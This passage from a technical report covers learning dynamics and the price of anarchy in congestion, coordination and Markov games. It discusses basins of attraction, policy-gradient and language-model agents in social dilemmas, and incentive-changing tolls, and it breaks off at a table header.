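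With projected gradient descent, these drivers jointly descend a convex potential, so a standard result guarantees that they reach equilibrium from any starting point if η is below 2/(pNᵖ). For ten roads and degree 4, this allows steps up to 50,000 times larger than the one the regret theorem prescribes for the last row of the table. Near the upper limit, the drivers would halve a small deviation in about a year instead of 47,000 years. To choose such a step, an agent still needs an upper estimate of how steeply delays can rise, and an agent that has only seen quiet days might badly underestimate it.

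Whether adapting the step size to experience helps depends on the rule. In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) let drivers learn faster when the two roads have looked equally good on average and more slowly when one has looked clearly better, with the rate never falling below a positive minimum. They proved that chaos persists under this rule. The averaging result above suggests that this happens because wildly swinging traffic makes the roads look equally good in the long run, so the drivers end up learning at close to their fastest rate.

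Memory loss, where old costs gradually count for less, may work better. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that it can prevent chaos, though according to *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) it does so only under certain conditions. Other changes to the learning rule are less promising. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) shows that the instability found with multiplicative weights also occurs in a much larger family of rules, in which agents minimise their accumulated past costs plus a penalty that discourages extreme strategies.

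There is little direct evidence from practical systems. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks, where multiplicative weights and a well-known variant failed to settle and did worse than a naive greedy rule. But the researchers who studied the variant blamed its poor results on slow stabilisation. One would expect that from step sizes that are too small, and it isn't evidence of chaos.

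All the models so far also assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities and learns at the same rate. This assumption matters most in games with a finite number of agents. Chotibut and colleagues extend their results to such games only by starting every agent at the same mixed strategy, which they acknowledge isn't typical. In the two-link game from the first section, agents that start with slightly different probabilities and take small steps end up on separate links.

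*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions for negligible drivers. Its population contains several types of driver, each with its own starting probabilities and its own a. If every type learns slowly enough, the drivers converge to an equilibrium, and a preprint by Bielawski and colleagues shows that a < 8 for every type is sufficient. If the two roads differ and every type learns fast enough, the system is chaotic. The total flow still averages out to its equilibrium value, although a single type's flow may not.

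These theorems leave out populations with both slow and fast learners, which are probably the most realistic case. Their update rule gives a partial answer. If type i makes up a share μᵢ of the traffic and uses the first road with probability xᵢ at equilibrium, each day multiplies a small deviation in the total flow by

1 − Σᵢ μᵢaᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

Since xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is at most 1/4, the equilibrium is stable against small deviations whenever the *average* of the aᵢ is below 8. For example, if half the drivers had a = 12, well above the threshold for two identical roads, and the other half had a = 2, the average would be 7 and the flow would still settle after a small disturbance.

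Differences in learning speed alone don't stabilize a population that learns too fast on average. Bielawski and colleagues simulated 999 types with a between 6 and 42, averaging about 24, and the traffic was still erratic after 20,000 rounds. In a smaller example with two types, the average cost rose above the equilibrium cost as soon as the equilibrium became unstable. Irregular traffic can have a lower average cost than regular oscillations, because the cost sometimes fell again as learning got faster and the motion became chaotic, but it never returned to the equilibrium level.

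## Which equilibrium gradient learning selects

With small enough steps, learners settle at an equilibrium in most potential games, but many of these games have several equilibria with very different costs. The price of anarchy describes only the worst equilibrium, which learners may reach from very few starting points. In the two-link game, for example, they reach it only if they start with exactly equal probabilities.

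### Weighting equilibria by their basins

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium. If the agents start at a random point, their chance of reaching an equilibrium is the share of starting points in its basin. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, used these chances to define the average price of anarchy. For agents with payoffs, it is

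optimal welfare ÷ (P₁W₁ + P₂W₂ + …)

where Pₖ is the probability of reaching equilibrium k and Wₖ is the welfare there. For agents with losses, it is the expected social cost divided by the optimal one. The usual assumption is that every starting point is equally likely.

Sakos and colleagues give two conditions for this average to be meaningful. First, learning must converge to a single Nash equilibrium from almost every starting point. If the agents only approach a set of equilibria, they could drift along a continuous line of them, and their welfare might never settle. Second, the set of possible end points must be finite. When both conditions hold, the average price of anarchy lies between the price of stability and the ordinary price of anarchy. Their convergence theorem shows that continuous-time gradient descent meets both conditions in almost all potential games.

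If a game has only one equilibrium and learners converge to it, the average equals the ordinary price of anarchy. Averaging therefore makes no difference in the effort game from the second section, where every starting point leads to the worst outcome.

### A coordination game solved exactly

Suppose two agents each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 1. If both choose B, each gets w, which is larger than 1. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Let x and y be the probabilities that they choose A. Each agent's expected payoff is

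xy + w(1 − x)(1 − y)

Its slope in x is y − w(1 − y), which equals (1 + w)(y − α) with α = w/(1 + w). Agent 1 therefore moves towards A only if agent 2 plays A with probability above α. Agents with payoffs step up the gradient, so in continuous time

dx/dt = (1 + w)(y − α) and dy/dt = (1 + w)(x − α)

Subtracting these equations shows that x − y shrinks towards zero. Adding them shows that x + y − 2α grows in proportion to itself and keeps its sign. The agents therefore move towards agreement and away from the line

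x + y = 2α = 2w/(1 + w)

Starting points above the line lead to A, and those below it lead to B. Agents that reach an edge of the square stay on the same side of the line.

The starting points that lead to A form a right triangle in one corner of the square. Its two short sides have length 2 − 2α = 2/(1 + w), so its area, and the chance of ending at the worse equilibrium, is 2/(1 + w)². The expected payoff is w minus that chance times w − 1, which gives

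average price of anarchy = w(1 + w)² / (w(1 + w)² − 2(w − 1))

For w = 2, the line is x + y = 4/3 and the triangle's area is 2/9. The expected payoff is (7/9) × 2 + (2/9) × 1 = 16/9, so the ratio is 2 ÷ (16/9) = 1.125.

| w | Chance of ending at A | Average price of anarchy | Ratio if the agents end at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 1.119 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 22% | 1.125 | 2 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 1.047 | 5 |
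| 10 | 1.7% | 1.015 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.02% | 1.0002 | 100 |

The average peaks at about 1.128, when w is near 1.78. As w increases further, ending at A wastes more, but the chance of ending there falls even faster. Sakos and colleagues give the ordinary price of anarchy as w, counting only the equilibria without randomisation. Both agents playing A with probability α is also an equilibrium, and it gives each an expected payoff of only w/(1 + w), so the full price of anarchy is w + 1. Both versions of the price of anarchy grow without limit as w increases.

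Learners that take steps of finite size η have the same boundary as long as η is below 1/(1 + w). With w = 2 and η = 0.1, agents that start at 0.9 and 0.4 end at B, because their starting values sum to 1.30, just below 4/3. If the second agent starts at 0.45 instead, the sum is 1.35 and they end at A.

### When the better equilibrium is the riskier one

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if no other equilibrium gives any agent more. In a symmetric game with two agents and two actions, it is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to an opponent who tosses a fair coin. In the coordination game, B is both. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so the two kinds of dominance can point to different equilibria. Panageas and Piliouras use these payoffs:

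| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent 1 hunts hare** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant. But against a coin toss, stag pays 2.5 on average and hare pays 3, so hare is risk-dominant.

Let x and y now be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 hunt stag. The slope of agent 1's payoff is 5y − 4y − 2(1 − y) = 3y − 2, the same as in the coordination game with w = 2, so the learners follow the same paths. They end up hunting stag only if x + y starts above 4/3, and they end up hunting hare from the other 78% of starting points. Their expected payoff is (2/9) × 5 + (7/9) × 2 = 2.67, so the average price of anarchy is 1.875, not far below the ordinary one of 2.5.

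If 4 is subtracted from an agent's payoff whenever the other agent hunts stag, this game becomes the coordination game. That 4 is a benefit each hunter brings the other, and neither hunter's gradient includes it, so the same equilibrium attracts 78% of starting points in both games. That equilibrium is the social optimum in the coordination game but the worse of the two equilibria in this one.

The average can also be far worse than 1.875. Suppose that hunting stag together gives each agent 100, a hare hunter gets 99 if the other hunts stag and 9 otherwise, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The slope is then 10y − 9, so only 2% of starting points lead to stag, and the average price of anarchy is about 9.2. Changing 100, 99 and 9 to 10,000, 9,999 and 99 raises the average to about 99.

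Sakos and colleagues studied symmetric potential games with two agents and two actions, with payoffs rescaled to 1 at the worse equilibrium and w at the better one. They proved that if the better (payoff-dominant) equilibrium is also risk-dominant, the average price of anarchy under gradient descent is at most 2. Risk dominance guarantees that at least half of the starting points lead to the better equilibrium. Since the worse equilibrium's payoff is positive, expected welfare is at least half the optimum.

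The factor of 2 is tight. In the coordination game with w = 100, suppose an agent who chooses B alone also receives a penalty just below 99. B is then barely risk-dominant, so each equilibrium attracts about half the starting points, and the ratio is about 1.98.

### Gradient descent and replicator dynamics

Basins depend on the learning rule as well as the game. Replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, multiplies the slope by x(1 − x), so an agent that is nearly certain of its action changes its strategy slowly. For the coordination game with w = 2, Panageas and Piliouras found the exact boundary between the basins using a quantity that stays constant along every path. The boundary is a curve on which x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y). Under replicator dynamics, the worse equilibrium attracts 26.4% of starting points, compared with 22.2% under gradient descent.

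The difference comes from starting points where the agents' probabilities of playing A are far apart. Suppose agent 1 starts by playing A with probability 0.1 and agent 2 with probability 0.995. Gradient descent quickly moves agent 2 away from A, and both end at B. Under replicator dynamics, agent 2 hardly moves at first, so agent 1 has time to switch to A.

Sakos and colleagues proved that in this class of games, gradient descent achieves higher average welfare than replicator dynamics if the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant, and lower average welfare if the other equilibrium is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, stubborn agents therefore do better, lowering the average price of anarchy from 1.875 to about 1.79. An agent that sees only its own payoffs may not know which equilibrium is risk-dominant, and so may not know which learning rule to choose.

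Panageas and Piliouras also bounded the average price of anarchy for some larger games under replicator dynamics. If a central agent plays the coordination game with any number of others, it is at most 1.42 for any w. They also studied N agents choosing among N identical machines, with social cost defined as the load on the busiest machine. From almost every starting point, the learners end up with one machine each, so the average price of anarchy is 1. If every agent instead chose at random, the load on the busiest machine would grow roughly like log N/log log N.

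The evidence for gradient descent in larger games comes from simulations. Sakos and colleagues gave two agents between 2 and 20 actions each, and the agents received a positive payoff only when both chose the same action. They drew 100 random games of each size and ran both learning rules from 1,000 starting points per game.

| Actions per agent | Gradient descent, mean (worst game) | Replicator dynamics, mean (worst game) |
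|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.12 (1.19) | 1.16 (1.23) |
| 5 | 1.14 (1.22) | 1.19 (1.30) |
| 10 | 1.13 (1.20) | 1.22 (1.38) |
| 20 | 1.11 (1.22) | 1.21 (1.28) |

The learners did much better than chance. With 20 evenly spaced payoffs, the ratio would be about 1.9 if they reached every matching pair equally often. But these games are easy for gradient descent, because an action with a higher payoff when the agents match is also less risky. The results are therefore weak evidence about games like the stag hunt, where the action with the higher payoff is riskier.

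### Why learners avoid the equilibria behind the 5/2 bound

In the three-agent congestion game that reaches the 5/2 bound for affine delays, the wasteful equilibrium is unstable, and gradient learners move away from it to the optimum. Piliouras and colleagues connect this instability to what makes the bound tight.

When a smoothness bound is exact, each agent at the worst equilibrium is indifferent between its current strategy and its strategy in the social optimum, so its gradient in that direction is zero. As at randomised equilibria, the potential's curvatures add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, the potential falls in some direction and the equilibrium is a saddle, even though no agent randomises. Because the equilibrium is at a corner of the strategy set, one still has to check that learners can move in a downhill direction.

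The other standard example is the triangle of roads from the first section, at the equilibrium where all four drivers take the detour. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the two drivers with the higher cost there go directly, and q₃ and q₄ the same for the other two. Using the cost differences that Piliouras and colleagues calculate, gradient descent near this equilibrium follows

dq₁/dt = 2q₂ − q₃ + 2q₄
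dq₂/dt = 2q₁ + 2q₃ − q₄
dq₃/dt = 2q₂ − q₁
dq₄/dt = 2q₁ − q₂

Some of these terms are negative, so a driver may at first move back towards the detour. But the weighted sum S = q₁ + q₂ + 0.414(q₃ + q₄) satisfies dS/dt = 2.414S, and projection at zero can only increase S. The drivers therefore leave this equilibrium unless they start exactly at it. When Piliouras and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics, the paths then led to the optimum, where everyone drives directly.

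A small change to the costs can make such an equilibrium stable, but its basin is tiny. If a fixed cost of 0.1 is added to each agent's efficient choice in the three-agent game, an agent that switches alone from the wasteful choice has a cost of 5.1 instead of 5, so the wasteful equilibrium attracts nearby learners. Its basin is the set of starting points where the three probabilities of choosing efficiently add up to less than 0.075, or about one in every 14,000. The ordinary price of anarchy is about 2.4, and the average price of anarchy is 1.0001.

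Piliouras and colleagues prove instability only for these standard examples, though they expect it in other games built to make a smoothness bound tight. Bad equilibria are not always unstable. In the coordination game and the stag hunt, the worse equilibrium is stable because an agent that deviates alone gets a lower payoff.

### Averaging does not remove the effect of constants

Piliouras and colleagues show that added constants distort the average price of anarchy just as they distort the ordinary one. They return to their game in which both agents always have the same loss, which is 1 at the good equilibrium, w at the bad one and w + 1 otherwise. After relabelling one agent's actions, the gradients match those of the coordination game. Gradient learners therefore reach the bad equilibrium with probability 2/(1 + w)², and the average price of anarchy is

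1 + 2(w − 1)/(1 + w)²

This is never above 1.25, a value it reaches at w = 3, although the ordinary price of anarchy has no upper limit.

If w = 2 and we subtract 0.99 from every loss, the basins stay the same, but the two equilibria have losses of 0.01 and 1.01 instead of 1 and 2. The average price of anarchy rises from 1.22 to 23.2, and it grows without bound as the subtracted amount approaches 1. Piliouras and colleagues show that every resource in the underlying congestion game can still have a positive delay that rises with load.

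They conclude that average ratios have no inherent game-theoretic or dynamical meaning. The basins of attraction do, and one can combine them with a measure that stays the same when a constant is subtracted from the losses. In this example, each agent's expected loss exceeds its loss at the optimum by 2/9 both before and after the subtraction.

### Where the agents start

The averages so far assume that every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, which is convenient for representing ignorance but often unrealistic. Suppose instead that each agent starts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, as a learner with no strong initial preference might. The two probabilities then add up to at most 1.2, which is below 4/3. In the coordination game with w = 2, the agents always reach the optimum, so the average price of anarchy is 1, compared with 1.125 for uniform starts. In the stag hunt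 they never reach it, and the average rises from 1.875 to 2.5.

Agents that inherit a convention can do much worse than the average over uniformly random starting points. If both start with a 90% chance of playing A in the coordination game, they stay with A for any w below 9. At w = 8, this gives them an eighth of the best available payoff, an outcome that uniformly random starting points lead to only 2.5% of the time.

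Panageas and Piliouras's measure has three parameters: the starting distribution, the learning rule and the definition of social cost. Neural networks complicate the first two. Random initial weights don't produce uniformly random strategies, and gradient descent on the weights moves the action probabilities along different paths from gradient descent on the probabilities themselves.

### Estimating basins in larger games

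The straight boundary in the coordination game is unusual. Sakos and colleagues note that a formula for the boundary does not always exist and that computing basins is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every game. Quantities that stay constant during learning can help in special cases. For the game with one central agent, Panageas and Piliouras found enough such quantities to predict the final equilibrium from any starting point without simulating the path.

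The usual alternative is to run the learners from many random starting points and count how many runs end at each equilibrium. The precision of this estimate doesn't depend on the number of agents or actions. With 1,000 runs, an equilibrium that attracts 22% of starting points will usually be the endpoint of 19% to 25% of the runs.

Counting works less well for equilibria that are rare but extremely costly. If an equilibrium attracts one starting point in 14,000 and has a social cost 14,000 times the optimum, it doubles the average price of anarchy, but 1,000 runs would miss it about 93% of the time. Simulation can estimate typical performance, but ruling out such an equilibrium requires a worst-case bound or some other limit on an equilibrium's cost.

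## Reinforcement learning agents: guarantees and measurements

In most of the games so far, an agent made one choice per round and knew the exact slope of its loss. Reinforcement learning agents make a sequence of choices, each of which can change the situation the other agents face later, and they learn from the rewards they happen to receive. Some convergence theorems and price-of-anarchy bounds extend to these agents only under stricter conditions, so much of the evidence about their inefficiency comes from training them and measuring the result.

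### Policies learned from samples

In each state of a Markov game, every agent picks an action. The state and everyone's actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's strategy is now a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Agent i's value Vᵢ is its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. Welfare is the sum of the agents' values.

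Policy gradient methods raise an agent's value by adjusting the parameters of its policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient is

∇Vᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Aᵢ(t) ∇ log πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action the agent took at step t. The advantage Aᵢ(t) is how much better that action turned out than the agent's average in that state. In practice, the agent plays some episodes, estimates the advantages from its rewards, and makes the better actions more likely.

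The regret bound for gradient descent doesn't carry over to these parameters, because it requires a convex loss and a maximum distance between parameter values. Suppose a single agent chooses between a good action with loss 0 and a bad one with loss 1. A softmax policy plays the good action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so the expected loss is 1/(1 + e^θ). This is an S-shaped curve in θ, so it isn't convex. There is also no maximum distance, because θ can be any real number, and the loss approaches its minimum of 0 only as θ goes to infinity.

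The curve is also nearly flat where p is close to 0. If θ starts at −5, the agent plays the good action 0.7% of the time. With η = 0.1, it needs about 1,600 steps to raise this to 50%, whereas projected gradient descent on p itself would need five.

With several steps per episode, convexity fails even if the agent adjusts its probabilities directly. Suppose the agent must open a door, which it does with probability p, and then pick up a coin worth 1, which it does with probability q, so its value is pq. At p = q = 0 both slopes are zero, because an agent that never opens the door learns nothing about the coin. Theorists often avoid this trap by assuming that every state occurs with positive probability under every policy, for example because some episodes start behind the door.

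Sampling adds noise to the gradient estimate. If an agent finds a reward in one episode out of 100 on average, 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain no reward, and the gradient estimated from such a batch is zero.

### Softmax policy gradient in Markov potential games

A Markov potential game has a potential function for the agents' values, so agents that each follow their own policy gradient climb that function together. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proved convergence results for such agents and named the price of anarchy in these games as an open question. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022) addressed that question for softmax policies in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*.

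Chen and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and small enough fixed steps, the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium in policies (a "Nash policy"). The theorem assumes that every state has a positive probability, that the potential is bounded and that the parameters converge. The last assumption already assumes much of what one would like to prove. As stated, it also excludes agents that become certain of an action, because their parameters go to infinity, but the proof uses only the convergence of the policies.

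To get a convergence rate, they add a penalty that keeps every action's probability away from zero. The Nash gap, the most any agent could gain by changing its policy alone, then falls below ε at some point within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The constants in this bound are large. Their smallest test game has two agents and four states, and they ran their experiments for 400 steps, but the formula requires more than ten billion steps to guarantee a gap of 1, about 2% of the best possible value.

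They also study natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to correct for flat regions like the one above. In the example with two actions, it needs 50 steps instead of 1,600. For softmax policies, it is the same as multiplicative weights applied to advantages. Their finite-time result for this method covers only a version in which each agent computes a near-best response while the others keep their policies fixed, and only the agent with the largest gain keeps its change. Independent learners would need a coordinator to do this.

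The welfare bound follows Roughgarden's smoothness argument, with values in place of losses. Write V for welfare. A Markov game is (α, β)-smooth if, for all joint policies π and π*,

Σᵢ Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) ≥ α V(π*) − β V(π)

As before, this implies that welfare at a Nash policy is at least α/(1 + β) of the optimum. Chen and colleagues define the price of anarchy as this share, so their values are at most 1, and lower values are worse.

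For the version in which agents take turns, they also limit how many policies during the run can be much worse than the bound. While welfare is that low, some agent can gain a lot by changing its policy, and its move raises the potential by a fixed factor. For example, with five agents, α = β = 1, exact best responses, and a potential that can grow at most tenfold, at most 58 policies can fall below 45% of the optimum, compared with the Nash bound of 50%. They prove no such result for agents that learn simultaneously. If those agents converge to a Nash policy, the bound applies to that policy but not to the ones before it.

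In the experiments, two, three or five agents share a reward and try to coordinate on one of two local states. Natural policy gradient converged fastest and reached the highest welfare, while plain softmax policy gradient was slowest and reached the lowest. Neural network policies improved on plain softmax, but with five agents even the best of them reached much lower welfare than natural policy gradient.

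Some of this inefficiency can come from agents coordinating on the wrong state. In the two-agent game, both agents always aiming for the worse state is an equilibrium, and it gives them about two-thirds of the best possible value. None of the inefficiency comes from conflicting interests, because the agents share the reward.

### Bounds that one can check, and learning from single samples

Checking smoothness for values is hard, because an agent that switches policy may change which states everyone visits. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that each agent's state depends only on its own actions, as with robots that move independently but share rewards. It also assumes that each agent sees only its own state. Then, when one agent switches policy, the others still move as before, so it is enough to check the smoothness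 inequality for the rewards at each step.

They show with a small example that a price-of-anarchy bound for each step is not enough. Two agents with the same reward each choose A or B once, and their choices apply in two rounds. In the first round, each gets 2 if they chose alike and nothing otherwise. In the second, each gets 1 for every agent that chose B. If the rounds are played separately, the worst equilibrium of the first gives half the optimum, and the only equilibrium of the second is optimal. Over both rounds together, each agent gets 2 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and 1 if they differ. One equilibrium of this combined game is for each agent to choose A with probability 3/4, which gives each an expected reward of 1.75, only 7/16 of the optimum.

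Gradient learners that adjust these probabilities directly would almost never stay at that equilibrium. In the previous section's calculation, 87.5% of random starting points lead both learners to choose B, and the rest lead both to choose A.

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns an approximate Nash policy from samples in potential games of this kind. The number of episodes its guarantee requires depends on the probability of the rarest state. In their test with three agents on a 7 × 7 grid, this dependence alone multiplies the required number by more than 10⁵⁶. They ran about 82,000 episodes, and the Nash gap still fell almost to zero.

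*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) removes a similar constant from the bounds, which can grow with the number of states. The result needs only an approximate potential, and each agent sees just its own realised cost, one sample per time step, with no resets. Ignoring logarithms, the average Nash gap over T steps shrinks as T^(−2/15), down to a floor set by the approximation errors. At that rate, making the shrinking part ten times smaller takes about 32 million times as many steps. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the rate improves to T^(−1/4), and the same reduction takes 10,000 times as many steps.

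These guarantees concern the Nash gap, but in a smooth game they also imply a guarantee about welfare. If smoothness guarantees a share α/(1 + β) of the optimum at a Nash policy, then average welfare falls short of that share by at most the agents' total average Nash gap divided by 1 + β. Applying this bound requires showing that the game is smooth, which nobody has done for most games that researchers use to train neural networks.

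### Commuters who learn at different speeds

*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* defines the "price of learning" as the expected social cost of the agents' policies at time t, divided by the optimal cost. The study simulates 200 commuters, 100 from each of two starting points, for 10,000 rounds, and repeats each run 40 times.

The commuters use Q-learning, which is not a gradient method on the policy. Each commuter keeps an estimate of how good every route is, and its learning rate sets how far each new result moves the estimate. It takes the route with the best estimate, except when it explores at random, which it does less over time. A tiny change in the estimates can switch a commuter from one route to another, so the results don't test the guarantees for gradient descent.

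One network is a version of Braess's paradox in which a new link raises the equilibrium cost from 300 to 400 while the optimum stays at 300. (The travel-time formulas printed in the study give an equilibrium cost of 400 with or without the link, so these totals seem to come from the standard Braess costs.) When all agents learned at the same rate, the price of learning settled between 1 and 1.33, the price of anarchy.

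The other network is a simplified Amsterdam metro. Its total equilibrium cost is 9,700 without the North–South line, 7,349 with it, and 6,648 with a hypothetical further link. The equilibrium is optimal in all three cases, so the price of anarchy is 1. Yet in the network without the North–South line, the price of learning rose well above 1 and then came back down, even with equal learning rates.

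The study kept the average learning rate at 0.2 and let one group learn up to five times as fast as the other. In the Braess network, the slower group had longer trips, although the overall price of learning was about the same as with equal rates. In the metro with the additional link, some combinations of rates also left the price of learning above 1 at the end of the run.

### Policy-gradient agents in social dilemmas

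In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. Some agents learned only from their own rewards, while others were also rewarded for how well the rest were doing. This report uses the second group as a cooperative benchmark. The results come from eight training runs per method.

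In Escape Room, five agents can leave through a door that opens only if at least three of them pull a lever at the same time. An agent loses 1 reward for pulling and gains 10 for leaving, so the best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, when three agents pull and two leave. Plain PPO agents never learned to pull, and their total was 0. Pulling lowers an agent's own reward and only helps others leave, so no agent gains by pulling first. The best cooperative agents reached 17.

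In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby. One method that made agents care about the others doubled the total of plain PPO, and agents that could see one another's true rewards achieved even more. The optimum is at least as high as these totals, so plain PPO reached at most half of it.

A group can also achieve a high total while dividing the work and the rewards unequally. In Clean Up, apples grow only while someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. The most productive group of five agents collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Another group shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally and collected only about 12% fewer apples.

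Results also depend on the number of agents. In a different set of Commons Harvest runs, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) found that groups of two to four agents sustained good harvests in all five training runs, while harvests collapsed with five to seven. A single agent did best, even though a larger group could in principle match it.

### Language models trained on their own reward

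Language models start with habits of cooperation learned from human text, so they might avoid these outcomes. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained each model against a copy of itself using GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each run's return with the average of similar runs.

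In the game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other. The agents' rock-paper-scissors hands determine who values the coins more, and each agent knows only its own hand. They exchange messages, then each states how many coins it wants. If the requests exceed ten, the agents receive coins in proportion to their requests. The total is highest when the agent that values the coins more gets all ten, which yields 100 per round, or an average of 50 per agent. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five coins, worth 27.5 on average.

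Agents trained on their own reward ended at exactly 27.5, while agents trained on the sum of both rewards reached 49.9. The first group truthfully told each other which hand they held, but still asked for every coin.

| Game | Reward per agent after training on own reward | Cooperative optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 | 1.82 |
| Split No-Comm (three kinds of item, values public, no messages) | about 82.5 | 127.5 | 1.55 |
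| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | about 1 | about 3 | about 3 |

The ratio for the prisoner's dilemma is the least meaningful, because the game's rewards have no natural zero. Every model earned a lower average reward in this game after training than before, which is more informative than the ratio. As in the effort game from the second section, training the agents on their own rewards moved them away from the optimum.

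Training on the summed reward works only if both agents are trained this way. When Piche and colleagues paired an agent trained this way with one trained on its own reward, the cooperative agent got 17.5 and the other got 50.6. They also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping, which averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy agents. But two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

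### When nobody can compute the optimum or the worst equilibrium

The social optimum can be worked out from the rules in Escape Room and Trust-and-Split, but it is unknown in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, so the best welfare achieved so far is used instead. The true optimum is at least that high, so dividing the best known welfare by the trained agents' welfare gives a lower bound on their inefficiency. The ratio of 2 in Commons Harvest is such a lower bound, and a better cooperative method could raise it.

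Bounding the agents' shortfall requires an upper bound on the optimum. In the grid game of Zhang and colleagues, the agents try to cover nine treasures for ten steps, so the total can't exceed 90. The trained agents reached about 50, so the optimum is at most about 1.8 times that. Zhang and colleagues put the optimum at about 70, or 1.4 times what the agents reached.

A proven bound can also give a tighter upper limit on the optimum. For one of the reward designs, every Nash policy achieves at least 63% of the optimum. The trained agents were very close to a Nash policy with a total of about 50, so the optimum can't be much above 79.

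None of these ratios is a price of anarchy. A ratio gives a lower bound on the price of anarchy only if the trained agents are at a Nash equilibrium, and even then a worse equilibrium may exist. One can test for equilibrium by freezing every agent but one and training that one further. A large gain proves that the agents were not at an equilibrium, but a small gain is only weak evidence that they were, because the training may have missed a better policy.

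A ratio also doesn't reveal why the agents fell short. They may have followed conflicting interests, or they may simply have learned badly, like agents with a shared reward that settle on the worse of two states. Training the same agents on the summed reward helps to separate these causes:

optimum ÷ own-reward result = (optimum ÷ summed-reward result) × (summed-reward result ÷ own-reward result)

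For Trust-and-Split this is 1.82 = 1.002 × 1.815, so nearly all of the gap comes from training each agent on its own reward. The factors separate the causes less accurately in harder games, where agents trained on a summed reward may struggle to tell which of them earned it. This could make them do badly in a way that doesn't affect agents trained on their own rewards, and the last factor would then understate the loss from self-interest.

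## Changing incentives during learning

In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on the sum of both rewards almost reached the optimum, which suggests changing what each agent learns from. The change has to affect the agents' gradients, and ideally it adds the externality eᵢ that an agent's own gradient leaves out.

### Tolls that supply the missing gradient

Suppose a fraction x of traffic uses the first of two roads, with delays c₁ and c₂. The total travel time is

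C(x) = x c₁(x) + (1 − x) c₂(1 − x)

and its slope in x is

[c₁(x) + x c₁′(x)] − [c₂(1 − x) + (1 − x) c₂′(1 − x)]

Selfish drivers compare only the two roads' travel times, c₁ and c₂. A marginal-cost toll also charges each driver for the delay they cause everyone else, which on the first road is x c₁′(x). A driver who then switches to the road with the lower sum of travel time and toll also lowers the total travel time.

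In Pigou's network, c₁ is x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on the first road, and c₂ is always one hour. The toll on the first road is worth x hours, so drivers are indifferent when x + x = 1. Half of them use each road, and the average trip falls from an hour to the optimal 45 minutes. But those on the first road spend 30 minutes driving and pay a toll worth another 30, so no driver is better off unless the authority returns the money.

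A fixed toll worth 30 minutes gives the same split, but the authority has to find the right amount. Suppose it lets traffic settle, then moves the toll a fraction β of the way towards the current externality, and repeats. With a toll of P hours, traffic settles at x = 1 − P, so each update multiplies the toll's distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2β. With β = 0.1 the toll converges. With β = 1 it never settles unless it starts at 1/2. For example, a toll that starts at 0.2 hours alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. Maheshwari and colleagues study schemes like this, in which incentives change more slowly than strategies, and give sufficient conditions for both to converge. Their designer needs the game's parameters to compute the externality, and they leave estimating these from the agents' behaviour to future work.

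Drivers may also care less about money than the designer assumes. If they weigh the toll at half its intended value, they settle where x + x/2 = 1, and the average trip takes 46.7 minutes. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) studies a generalised marginal-cost toll for drivers with different sensitivities and finds that it can modestly reduce worst-case congestion.

With countable agents, the toll on a resource with k users is (k − 1)(c(k) − c(k − 1)). An agent's delay plus toll then changes by exactly as much as the social cost whenever that agent moves, so the social cost becomes the potential. Small gradient steps can only lower it. But the game can still have bad equilibria, as Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, showed by computing the worst ratios for polynomial delays:

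| Degree of delays | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best toll using only the resource's own delay function | Earlier tolls using the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
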